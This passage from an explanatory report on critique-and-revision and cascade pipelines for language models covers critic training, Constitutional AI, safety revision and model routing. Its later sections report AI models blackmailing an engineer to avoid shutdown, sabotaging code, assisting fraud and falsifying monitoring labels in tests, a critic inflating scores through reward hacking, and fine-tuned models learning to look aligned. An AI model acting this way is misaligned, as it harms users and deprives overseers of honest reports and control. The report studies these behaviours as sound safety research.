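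Xi and colleagues also found that drafting, criticising and revising K answers and then taking a vote was more efficient than voting over 3K plain answers. This conflicts with Mirzaei's finding that no self-correction method reliably beat voting at equal compute. Training may explain the difference, since Xi and colleagues trained both the critic and the reviser, while Mirzaei's models had no training in self-correction. The comparison by Xi and colleagues counts samples instead of tokens and leaves out the compute used for training. They also say they report the best results from training, which may overstate the method's benefit if they used the test questions to choose them.

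### Critics for writing and research

An essay has no test to pass, so a judge model has to compare the revision with the draft. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) defined a critique's usefulness as how often a judge preferred the resulting revisions to the draft. They generated five revisions from each critique and had the judge compare each with the draft twice, swapping the order to offset any bias towards the answer shown first. A critique whose revisions won seven of the ten comparisons and lost three scored 0.7.

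They compared this with the more obvious method of training the critic to write more like the critiques a judge rates as better. The table gives the average usefulness score, multiplied by 100, over dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. GPT-4 was the judge in this test.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on preferred revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
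| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.4 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 82.2 | – | – |

A 7B critic trained on revisions beat a model of the same generation that was ten times its size but lacked this training, and an 8B critic trained the same way slightly beat LLaMA-3-70B. Size still mattered on tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, accuracy across the drafters was 42.1% before revision, 71.0% with the trained 8B critic and 76.1% with LLaMA-3-70B, which had not been trained on revisions.

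Human judgments confirmed that an impressive critique is not necessarily a useful one. Judges preferred the revision-trained 8B model's critiques to those of the critique-trained model by only 8.5 percentage points, and to LLaMA-3-70B's by 50.5 points. They preferred the resulting revisions by nearly equal margins, 20.5 points over the critique-trained model's and 19.5 points over LLaMA-3-70B's.

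A weakness of Yu and colleagues' reward is that a capable reviser may improve a text without using the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to address this. Their judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, then scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect improved. They call a critic trained this way actor-conditioned because the reward depends on what one particular reviser (the actor) can do with the advice.

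Before any training, they repeated the critic-size comparison on 1,000 writing tasks. Replacing an 8B critic with a 32B or 70B one raised the judge's rating of the critiques in all five comparisons, but the revisions' scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Using a larger reviser with the same draft and critique raised the revisions' scores by 0.31 to 0.56 points. This agrees with Yang and colleagues and extends their result to long-form writing.

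One of Kim and colleagues' examples suggests why the larger critics added so little. For a martial-arts story, the 8B critic suggested adding a rival character and expanding the mentor's part, and an 8B reviser made most of those changes. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated that critique higher, but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

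They also ran the control missing from Yang and colleagues' study, giving the reviser a critique of a different text. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts scored 72.33 on a 100-point scale before revision.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| Trained 8B critic, critique of a different text | +0.55 |
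| Untrained 120B critic | +1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic, critique of this text | +2.78 |

The content of the trained critic's advice matters, because most of the gain disappears when the reviser gets a critique written for another text. About a third of the gain comes from revising without any critique. The untrained critic, gpt-oss-120B, added only half a point to what the reviser achieved alone, which helps explain why the choice between untrained critics often makes little difference.

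Kim and colleagues then trained the drafter on the revisions to improve its answers in a single call. This raised the score of its unrevised answers from 72.33 to 75.41 with the untrained 120B critic and to 75.96 with the trained 8B one. Alternately training the critic and the drafter raised it to 76.72. The reported standard deviations are about 0.1, but they measure variation between sets of outputs from one trained model, and a second training run might differ by more.

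The critic's training also has to suit the reviser. With critics trained for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the Qwen3-8B drafter scored 74.62 and 75.08, both lower than with the untrained 120B critic. A team that trains a critic for one model may lose much of the benefit when it replaces that model.

### Shared errors

A critic is less likely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If each chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher when the two models shared a developer or base architecture, or when both were accurate.

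Agreement of this kind doesn't have to come from shared training. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so any capable model may be more likely to choose them. A critic that shares the mistake will approve the wrong answer whatever the cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using a different measure of similarity, which also counts agreement on right answers and takes account of the probabilities that models give to each option. A model might also be lenient towards text in its own style, which would be a separate bias from making the same mistakes.

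A made-up example shows how a weaker critic could catch more errors. Suppose a drafter answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 900 right. The critic answers every question itself and flags each draft that disagrees with its answer.

- A critic related to the drafter is 90% accurate. It makes the drafter's exact mistake on 60 of the 100 wrong drafts and answers the other 40 correctly. Its remaining 40 errors fall on questions the drafter got right.
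- An unrelated critic is only 80% accurate, but its errors fall evenly. It gets 20 of the 100 questions with wrong drafts wrong and happens to choose the drafter's option on about 7 of them. It also gets 180 of the other 900 questions wrong.

Suppose also that the reviser fixes 60% of the wrong drafts it receives. The last two columns give the net change in correct answers if the reviser breaks 10% or 40% of the correct drafts that the critic flags.

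| Critic | Wrong drafts flagged | Right drafts flagged | Net change, 10% broken | Net change, 40% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related, 90% accurate | 40 | 40 | +20 | +8 |
| Unrelated, 80% accurate | 93 | 180 | +38 | −16 |

The unrelated critic catches more than twice as many errors but also flags many more correct drafts. It is the better choice only if the reviser breaks fewer than about 23% of the correct drafts that the critic flags. An unrelated critic is therefore most useful when the reviser can disregard mistaken criticism or when tests can reject a bad revision.

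The CodeContests results look somewhat like this. When GPT-4o was the drafter, critiques from the untrained Qwen model led to more fixes than GPT-4o's own critiques, but also to twice as many broken programs. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen critic also led to more fixes and more broken programs, but did better overall. On MBPP+, an extension of MBPP, it led to slightly fewer fixes and more broken programs. Qwen may simply find fault more readily, so these results don't prove that independence was the cause. The same caveat applies to the CriticBench study, where some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model did.

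### Size, training and independence

Yang and colleagues varied the size of their critics, but all the critics were untrained and came from the same family as the drafter. The small effect of size therefore doesn't show whether training or independence matters. The lack of independence may even have helped keep that effect small. If accurate models share more of their errors, a 32B critic may share more errors with a 32B drafter than a 0.6B critic does, which would cancel part of its advantage in skill. Nobody seems to have tested this.

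The evidence for training is the strongest of the three. Trained critics beat larger untrained ones in separate experiments on code and on writing, though not on every benchmark. To use this approach, developers need to be able to train a model and score the revisions. Most of these critics were closely related to the drafters they helped, so a critic doesn't have to be independent to be useful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a Qwen critic trained for a Qwen reviser beat gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model from a different developer. But independence may matter more on questions with one right answer, because a weak essay rarely results from a single mistake that the drafter and critic share.

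Independence is the easiest of the three for a designer to change, since it only requires choosing a critic from another developer, as GitHub has done for its coding assistant (described below). It is also the least tested. A fair test would give the same drafts to two critics that are equally accurate on their own, one from the drafter's model family and one from outside it. It would compare the errors they catch and the correct drafts they wrongly flag.

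## Do critique and revision reduce harmful or misaligned outputs?

A critic can look for harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, as well as wrong answers. In most published experiments, critique and revision removed much of the harmful content, and developers have trained models on the revised answers with good results. It is much less clear which stage needs the stronger model, because most of these experiments used the same model for every stage.

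### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label them. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the same model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal about its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.

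These requests came from a list of 16 principles called a constitution. Each principle paired a critique request with a revision request. Many of the principles were general and similar to each other, while others targeted a particular kind of harm. The pipeline ran four rounds per prompt. Each round used a randomly drawn principle and started from the previous revision. The critique and revision prompts also contained worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, or the reverse.

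Bai and colleagues ran this procedure on 182,831 prompts, about 42,500 written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. In a second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair. Those choices supplied all the harmlessness labels for reinforcement learning, and human labels covered only helpfulness.

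Crowdworkers who compared the models found the one fine-tuned on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for harm. They also found it less helpful than either. The second phase, which trained it on choices between answers, then made it less harmful than both. Revision was therefore a useful first step, but a good part of the final improvement came from the second phase.

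Bai and colleagues scored the revisions themselves with a preference model, which is trained on human comparisons to rate answers. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the helpfulness score fell. In the samples they read, the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made only minor improvements. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness score.

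Bai and colleagues warn that the preference model behind these scores becomes less reliable at the high end of its scale. They also suspect that its training data rewarded evasive answers, because earlier crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless answer, even when it was a canned refusal. Some of the rise in harmlessness scores could therefore reflect answers that engaged less with the question, although the researchers say the revisions were rarely evasive.

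In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already advises against theft and mentions food banks, which leaves the later rounds little to fix. The second critique calls this answer perfect, but the pipeline still requires a revision. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children, and the final answer no longer says that theft is illegal.

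### Is the written critique needed?

Bai and colleagues also tested asking for a revision directly, without a critique. With small models, revisions that followed a critique were generally less harmful than direct ones. With large models, both scored about the same, with revisions that followed a critique very slightly ahead. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts.

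The revision request probably explains much of this, because it already included an instruction to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content. A large model could follow that instruction without a list of faults, but a small model may have needed the critique to find the passage to remove. This would fit the earlier suggestion that a strong reviser can find many errors without help.

The experiment doesn't show whether a small reviser would gain more from a large critic, because the same model filled every role, so the critic and reviser were always the same size. It also used blatant harms. A current model would probably recognise advice on shoplifting as harmful without a critique, but it might still need one to catch a subtler harm, such as a biased assumption in a long report.

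A separate test in the paper suggests that model strength matters for detecting harm. Models chose the better answer in each of 438 pairs, most of them written to test helpfulness, honesty or subtle harms. Accuracy rose with model size, and step-by-step reasoning improved the larger models' accuracy further. A stronger model can therefore be better at recognising harm even when its written critique adds little to the revision.

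### Small open models

Two studies from 2025 tried the method on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than Anthropic's. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang had Llama 3 8B draft, criticise and revise about 11,000 answers to harmful questions, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one in each pair, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices.

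| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

Some of the improvement may have come from the choices made by GPT-4o, the stronger model, because the table doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the revisions. The final model also sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which ended in strings of emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

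Zhang attributes the loss of helpfulness to refusals. But repetition may be partly responsible, because about four fifths of the loss was in the second turn of the conversation, and a first answer that ends in a loop makes it harder to write a good second one. Zhang proposes having a more advanced model check the revisions before training. That could help with problems of meaning, but a simple program could have removed the repeated emojis. Zhang also suggests that larger models avoid the problem, but the study didn't test any.

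Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested revision without training on the results. They first altered four models to suppress refusals, so that existing safety training would not hide the effect of revision. They then gave each model 90 harmful prompts. Revision clearly reduced harmful answers from the two Llama-based models but did much less for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

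The models failed at different stages. Gemma and Qwen mostly failed at critique because they didn't recognise the draft as harmful, and some of their critiques suggested improvements to the harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B often identified the problem but failed at revision, adding warnings to the harmful answer instead of refusing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, made both kinds of mistake but produced the fewest harmful revisions.

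Suppressing refusals may have caused part of the difference between model families. It barely affected the Llama-based models on other tests, but Qwen's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The altered Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice safety test, so it seems to have kept the relevant knowledge but not applied it in open-ended critiques.

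The revision prompt instructed every model to refuse if the question itself was harmful, regardless of the critique. Gemma and Qwen often didn't refuse after an approving critique. Bai and colleagues' large models didn't need the critique, but these small revisers apparently couldn't correct for a bad one.

### Revising at run time

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models could avoid stereotyping and discrimination when instructed to. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and training on human feedback. They called this moral self-correction, but a model can follow such an instruction without first writing a bad draft. The result is therefore mainly historical evidence that stronger models follow moral instructions better.

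Later work disagreed about how large a model must be to correct itself morally and how well models can do it. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) contests the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from tests of models' behaviour and internal states that the models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback.

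A fair test of revision has to include the rules in the drafting prompt. The original version of the Self-Refine task that Huang and colleagues reran left them out. The quality of the drafts also matters. In *Constitutional AI*, the helpful-only drafts were mostly harmful, so revision had few harmless drafts to make worse.

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included the whole constitution in the drafting prompt. The model then scored its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and wrote a critique and a revision only if a score fell below the threshold. The same model performed every step. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 500 prompts for each of two constitutions. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which an answer violated a principle.

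| Model | Twelve principles: draft | Twelve principles: final answer | Ten principles: draft | Ten principles: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Revision reduced violations in every case, so including the rules in the drafting prompt had not prevented them all. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three, removed the smallest share of its violations with both constitutions (27% and 45%). Within the GPT-4.1 family, however, Bell and colleagues found that the smallest model benefited most. A weak model can gain more just because it starts with more violations.

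Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that the models' training had not covered, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from outside the West, so many of these violations were not harms in the usual sense. The drop from 47.3% to 13.3% therefore mainly shows that Claude Haiku 3.5 followed unusual instructions better on a second attempt. GPT-4.1's verdicts are reasonably reliable here, as they matched human judgments about as often as people agreed with each other.

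Bell and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Self-Refine adapted to constitutions, using GPT-4.1-mini.

| Method | Violations, twelve unusual principles | Tokens | Violations, familiar principles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 7.72% | 742 | 0.27% | 159 |
| Reflect | 3.45% | 3,717 | 0.20% | 591 |
| Self-Refine, one round | 1.84% | 7,277 | 0.60% | 4,502 |
| Self-Refine, all rounds | 1.40% | 20,744 | 0.53% | 9,267 |

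On the unusual principles, one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect but used twice as many tokens. The paper calls the two methods' violation rates comparable, but a designer who cares most about rare failures might find the extra tokens worthwhile. On the familiar principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, Self-Refine slightly raised the violation rate, as the break-even condition predicts when almost every draft is already acceptable. But if this test also used 500 prompts, the four rates correspond to only 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations, so chance could explain the difference.

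*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern with feedback from a separate auditor model. In one version of the system, revision repaired 15 answers and damaged 4. In another, which started with better drafts, revision repaired 10 and damaged 13. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) guards against such damage by making the model write either KEEP or REVISE before any critique, and its revision prompt includes an instruction not to over-correct.

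### Making training data by revision

Anthropic still used this approach in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the company's constitution to critique and revise its own responses during training. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that the method has changed a great deal since 2023 and that Claude now uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data.

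Other developers divide the work differently:

- In *Thomson* (2026), the model in training writes the draft and three open models rewrite it under a constitution. The developers then train the model to prefer the rewritten answers. Human experts also edited or rewrote some answers themselves.
- In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic returns a short list of required changes and the reviser may act only on those. The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the revised answers.
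- In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 writes the questions and gpt-oss-20b answers them with a constitution in its prompt. The pipeline discards answers that break the constitution instead of revising them.

Discarding answers avoids the risk of a careless revision, but it fails if the drafter rarely produces an answer worth keeping. Using several models doesn't reveal which stage needed the strongest one. To find out, a developer would have to replace the model at one stage, retrain on the new data and compare the trained models.

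Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Teaching Claude Why* by removing the rewriting step. They wanted to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful that nobody asked for. In earlier tests with fictional companies, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in scenarios that gave it the chance.

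Their best training data had nothing to do with such scenarios. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The pipeline had six steps:

1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs difficult advice.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and improve that message.
5. Draft an answer, with a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
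6. Review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The table gives the misalignment rates of Claude Sonnet 4 after training on several datasets. The "test-like scenarios" resembled those in the evaluation.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, keeping only transcripts with good behaviour | 15% |
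| Test-like scenarios, with drafts written under instructions about values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Ethical advice, full pipeline | 1% |
| Ethical advice, without improving the user's message (step 4) | 2% |
| Ethical advice, without rewriting the answer (step 6) | 19% |

Training on the advice data without its final rewrite was barely better than no extra training, but 3 million tokens of the rewritten advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. This is strong evidence that rewriting can matter a great deal when developers train on the result.

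The rewriting step was also where the model received the relevant section of the constitution, so removing the step removed that text as well. The result therefore doesn't prove that the pipeline needed a draft to rewrite. A useful control would give the model the same section and ask it to answer without a draft, as Ning and colleagues did when they tested whether a revising model was just solving the problem again. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that newer models could draft and rewrite the answer in one step, in which case the draft may have contributed little.

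The experiment also didn't test a stronger reviser, since Claude Sonnet 4 did every stage. Anthropic had a larger model, Claude Opus 4, but the researchers didn't use it because it was more prone to agentic misalignment. They chose a model partly for its default behaviour, which is separate from how well it performs tasks.

### When the critic's score rises but the text doesn't improve

A pipeline that keeps revising until its critic approves the output may raise the critic's score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed that it can happen within a single series of prompts, with no change to the model's weights.

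The experiment started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both critic and reviser. As critic, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. As reviser, it then rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds. Three human readers scored each version using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

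With GPT-3.5, the critic and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the critic's scores rose well above the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell while the critic's stayed high. Pan and colleagues also showed each version to a copy of the critic that had not taken part in the revisions, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. The inflation therefore came from taking part in the revisions and not only from using a model as a judge.

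In one sample series, for example, a student describes learning to lead a choral speaking team. The critic asks for deeper reflection on how the experience shaped the student's leadership style. The reviser changes a few words and adds two stock sentences at the end, saying that the experience shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The critic then raises its depth score from 7 to 9 and praises the deeper reflection.

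Pan and colleagues suspected that the two roles made the same mistakes because they saw the same conversation. They varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider at three rounds than at one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

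A critic that saw one earlier round inflated its scores when the reviser also saw one, but not clearly when the reviser saw three. This is surprising if the critic inflates its scores just because it remembers its own advice. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. The result for the fresh critic is easier to apply, since a designer can have a new call score the final text without showing it the earlier rounds.

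GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the readers did in the middle rounds, but the readers' scores rose again in later rounds. A stronger model may be less prone to the problem, though a comparison of two old models is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues did not pair different models, so we don't know whether a strong reviser would exploit a weak critic more easily. This matters for a pipeline with a cheap critic, especially if the critic decides when to stop revising.

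The essays contained nothing harmful, but the same problem can affect safety training. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long against a preference model, it became overly harsh and began adding stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A reader might find such answers less useful, even though the preference model scored them highly.

### Harmful text and misaligned tendencies

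A critic can identify instructions for stealing groceries as harmful from the text alone. A misaligned tendency is harder to detect because a model may act against the intentions of its users or developers in some circumstances but give answers that show no sign of this in others. Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in about a fifth of the test scenarios described above, but a critic would probably have found little to object to in its answers to ordinary questions.

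Revision at run time can block a particular output, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to produce others like it. With agents, the critic also has to review each risky action before the software carries it out, because revising an agent's final report can't undo a threatening email it has already sent.

Kutasov and colleagues' results show that training on revised answers can change how a model tends to behave, but the change may be small even when the training text shows good behaviour. In the filtered test-like scenarios, every transcript showed the assistant declining to do harm, yet training on them lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The transcripts that lowered it to 3% also showed good behaviour, but more often explained the ethical reasons for it. A critic that checked only the assistant's actions would have approved both sets.

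A good score on a familiar test can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

Training on revised answers can also teach a model to look aligned. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers, and its average score for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, even without the constitution in the prompt. But the Reflect pipeline could produce worse final answers with fine-tuned models than with an ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to name the principles and copy the structure of a good answer, so their self-evaluation missed real violations.

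A critic may also share the drafter's tendencies, just as related models share errors. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. The falsified labels are especially relevant because a critic's verdict on a draft is the same kind of label. If a critic would misreport what it finds, a stronger one could do so more convincingly.

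Kutasov and colleagues could test how much this matters for training data by having Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 rewrite the same drafts. If the model trained on Opus 4's rewrites were more misaligned, the reviser's behaviour would matter more than its strength at that stage.

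## When should a stronger model be called only if it is needed?

The pipelines described so far run every stage on every query, even when the first draft is good. A cascade starts with a cheap model and calls a stronger one only if the cheap model's answer fails a test. A router chooses between the models before either has written anything. Both can save a lot of money, but only if they can predict when the stronger model will do better.

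### How a cascade works

A two-model cascade has four steps:

1. The cheap model answers the query.
2. A test gives the answer a confidence score.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system returns the cheap answer.
4. If it doesn't, the system escalates: it sends the query to the stronger model and returns that model's answer.

Let c₁ be the cost of a cheap call, c₂ the cost of a strong call and q the share of queries that the cascade escalates. The expected cost per query is

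c₁ + q·c₂

Suppose a cascade runs the cheap model on every query, at cost c₁, and escalates a fraction q of queries to the strong model, at cost c₂. Its average cost per query is c₁ + qc₂, which is less than c₂ only if q is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the strong model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of queries. If the strong model costs only twice as much, the limit is 50%. If the test that decides whether to escalate has its own cost, that cost is added to every query.

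These have to be actual costs, not listed prices. On the workload described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash cost more than GPT-5.2 despite its lower listed price, so a cascade that tried Gemini 3 Flash first would cost more than calling GPT-5.2 directly, even if it never escalated.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per query and gets 700 of 1,000 queries right. A strong model costs 10 units per query and gets 880 right: 680 of those 700 and 200 of the other 300. Of the cheap model's answers, 240 of the 300 wrong ones and 70 of the 700 right ones fail the test, so q is 31%. If the strong model does as well on the escalated queries as on others of the same kind, the results are as follows.

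| System | Right answers | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 700 | 1.0 |
| Strong model only | 880 | 10.0 |
| Escalating a random 31% | 756 | 4.1 |
| Cascade with this test | 858 | 4.1 |
| Cascade with a perfect test | 900 | 4.0 |

The test accepts 60 wrong answers, 40 of which the strong model would have corrected. It sends 310 answers to the strong model, and 150 of these calls gain nothing. In 70 of them, the original answer was already right, and the strong model gets two of those wrong. The other 80 are cases where the strong model fails to correct a wrong answer, out of 240 wrong answers sent to it. A higher threshold would let fewer wrong answers through but cause more needless calls.

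Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a score improves on random escalation. It uses AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the score's AUROC for whether the cheap model is right, and A₂ is the same score's AUROC for whether the strong model is right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy is

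a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

With the accuracies above and an A₁ of 0.8, the average gain is 6.3 points if the score is unrelated to the strong model's success (A₂ = 0.5). If A₂ is also 0.8, the gain is only 3.1 points. A score like the second one mostly measures how hard a question is, so a pipeline that uses it escalates many questions that the strong model can't answer either.

### Learned scorers, self-checks and routers

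Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, trained a small language model to predict whether an answer to a query is right. An optimiser then chose three models, their order, and the score thresholds for accepting an answer from the first two. On HEADLINES, where the task is to infer from a news headline how the gold price moved, the cascade tried GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and called GPT-4 only if that answer was also rejected.

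FrugalGPT's best-known result is a 98% cost saving on HEADLINES while matching GPT-4's accuracy. The savings were 73% on a legal classification task and 59% on a reading task. With a larger budget on HEADLINES, it cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5 points more accurate. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the 98% and 80% figures don't conflict because they describe different settings of the same system.

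All these savings depend on prices from March 2023 and on short tasks with easily scored answers. The scorer also needs labelled examples that resemble the real queries. Chen, Zaharia and Zou show one query for which the cascade called all three models, even though they gave the same answer, because the first two answers scored too low to be accepted.

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measures confidence without a trained scorer. The smaller model answers a question about a passage, then checks several times whether its answer fits the passage. The confidence score is the share of checks that support the answer. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, although the passage gave the date as about 2737 BC, and then rejected that answer when checking it.

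AutoMix can compare this score with a threshold or pass it to a small planning program. The program treats the score as noisy evidence of how hard the question is and chooses the action with the highest expected value of performance − λ·cost, where λ sets how much cost matters. On one dataset, the program learned that very low confidence often meant no model could answer, so it kept the cheaper model's answer instead of paying for a stronger model that would probably fail too.

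In AutoMix, Aggarwal and colleagues priced the cheap model's self-check the same as its answer, so the expected cost was 2c₁ + q·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a cheap and a strong call and q is the share of queries sent to the strong model. They assumed that GPT-4 cost 60 to 200 times as much as the cheap models, which made the check's cost almost negligible by comparison. AutoMix more than halved the cost for comparable performance, and on many datasets it began to show good gains once the strong model cost ten times as much as the cheap one. The check would be harder to justify with a cheap reasoning model that writes thousands of thinking tokens each time.

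Aggarwal and colleagues also tested AutoMix and a FrugalGPT scorer on 15 combinations of cheap model and dataset. AutoMix with the planning program gave better value than mixing the two models at random in all 15, while the scorer gave worse value than random mixing in four. However, every task supplied a text to check the answer against. The researchers say AutoMix isn't designed for factual questions without such a text, which fits the earlier evidence that models struggle to check themselves without outside information.

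In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between a weak and a strong model from the query alone. A router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if the estimate reaches a threshold. The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Few votes compared any particular pair of models, so the researchers grouped models into tiers and learned from votes between tiers. They added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, at a cost of around $700.

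Ong and colleagues report that routing queries between a stronger and a weaker model cut costs by more than half without losing quality. In one test with GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, sending about 37% of queries to GPT-4 closed half the quality gap between the two models. Random routing would need to send 50% to do the same.

A router skips the cheap model on every query it sends to the strong one. In the made-up example, it would cost 3.8 units per query instead of 4.1 if it sent the same 31% to the strong model. The saving is small, and the router has to choose a model without seeing the cheap model's answer. A router makes more sense when the two models' prices are close, when users can't wait for two answers, or when the answer is hard to test, as with a long report.

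### Combining routing and cascading

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) combines the two in a method called cascade routing. The method estimates the quality and cost of every set of models it could run, subtracts λ times the cost from the quality, and picks the set with the highest result. It runs the cheapest model in that set, updates its estimates using the answer, and chooses again. Unlike an ordinary cascade, it can skip the cheap model or go back to it.

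In one of their examples, the first model has an estimated quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, and the second has an estimated quality of 0.8 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.1, the first model scores 0.45, the second 0.70 and the pair 0.65, so the method starts with the second. If that model's answer is poor and its estimated quality falls to 0.1, stopping scores 0 and adding the first model scores 0.35, so the method runs the cheaper first model next.

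The table shows some of their results. Each score is the average quality, in percent, over a range of budgets. The simple mix alternates between models regardless of the query. For RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from eleven models, the researchers simulated good and bad quality estimates by adding different amounts of noise to the true values.

| Method | RouterBench, good estimates | RouterBench, bad estimates | SWE-Bench, ten models | Classification, Llama models |
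|---|---|---|---|---|
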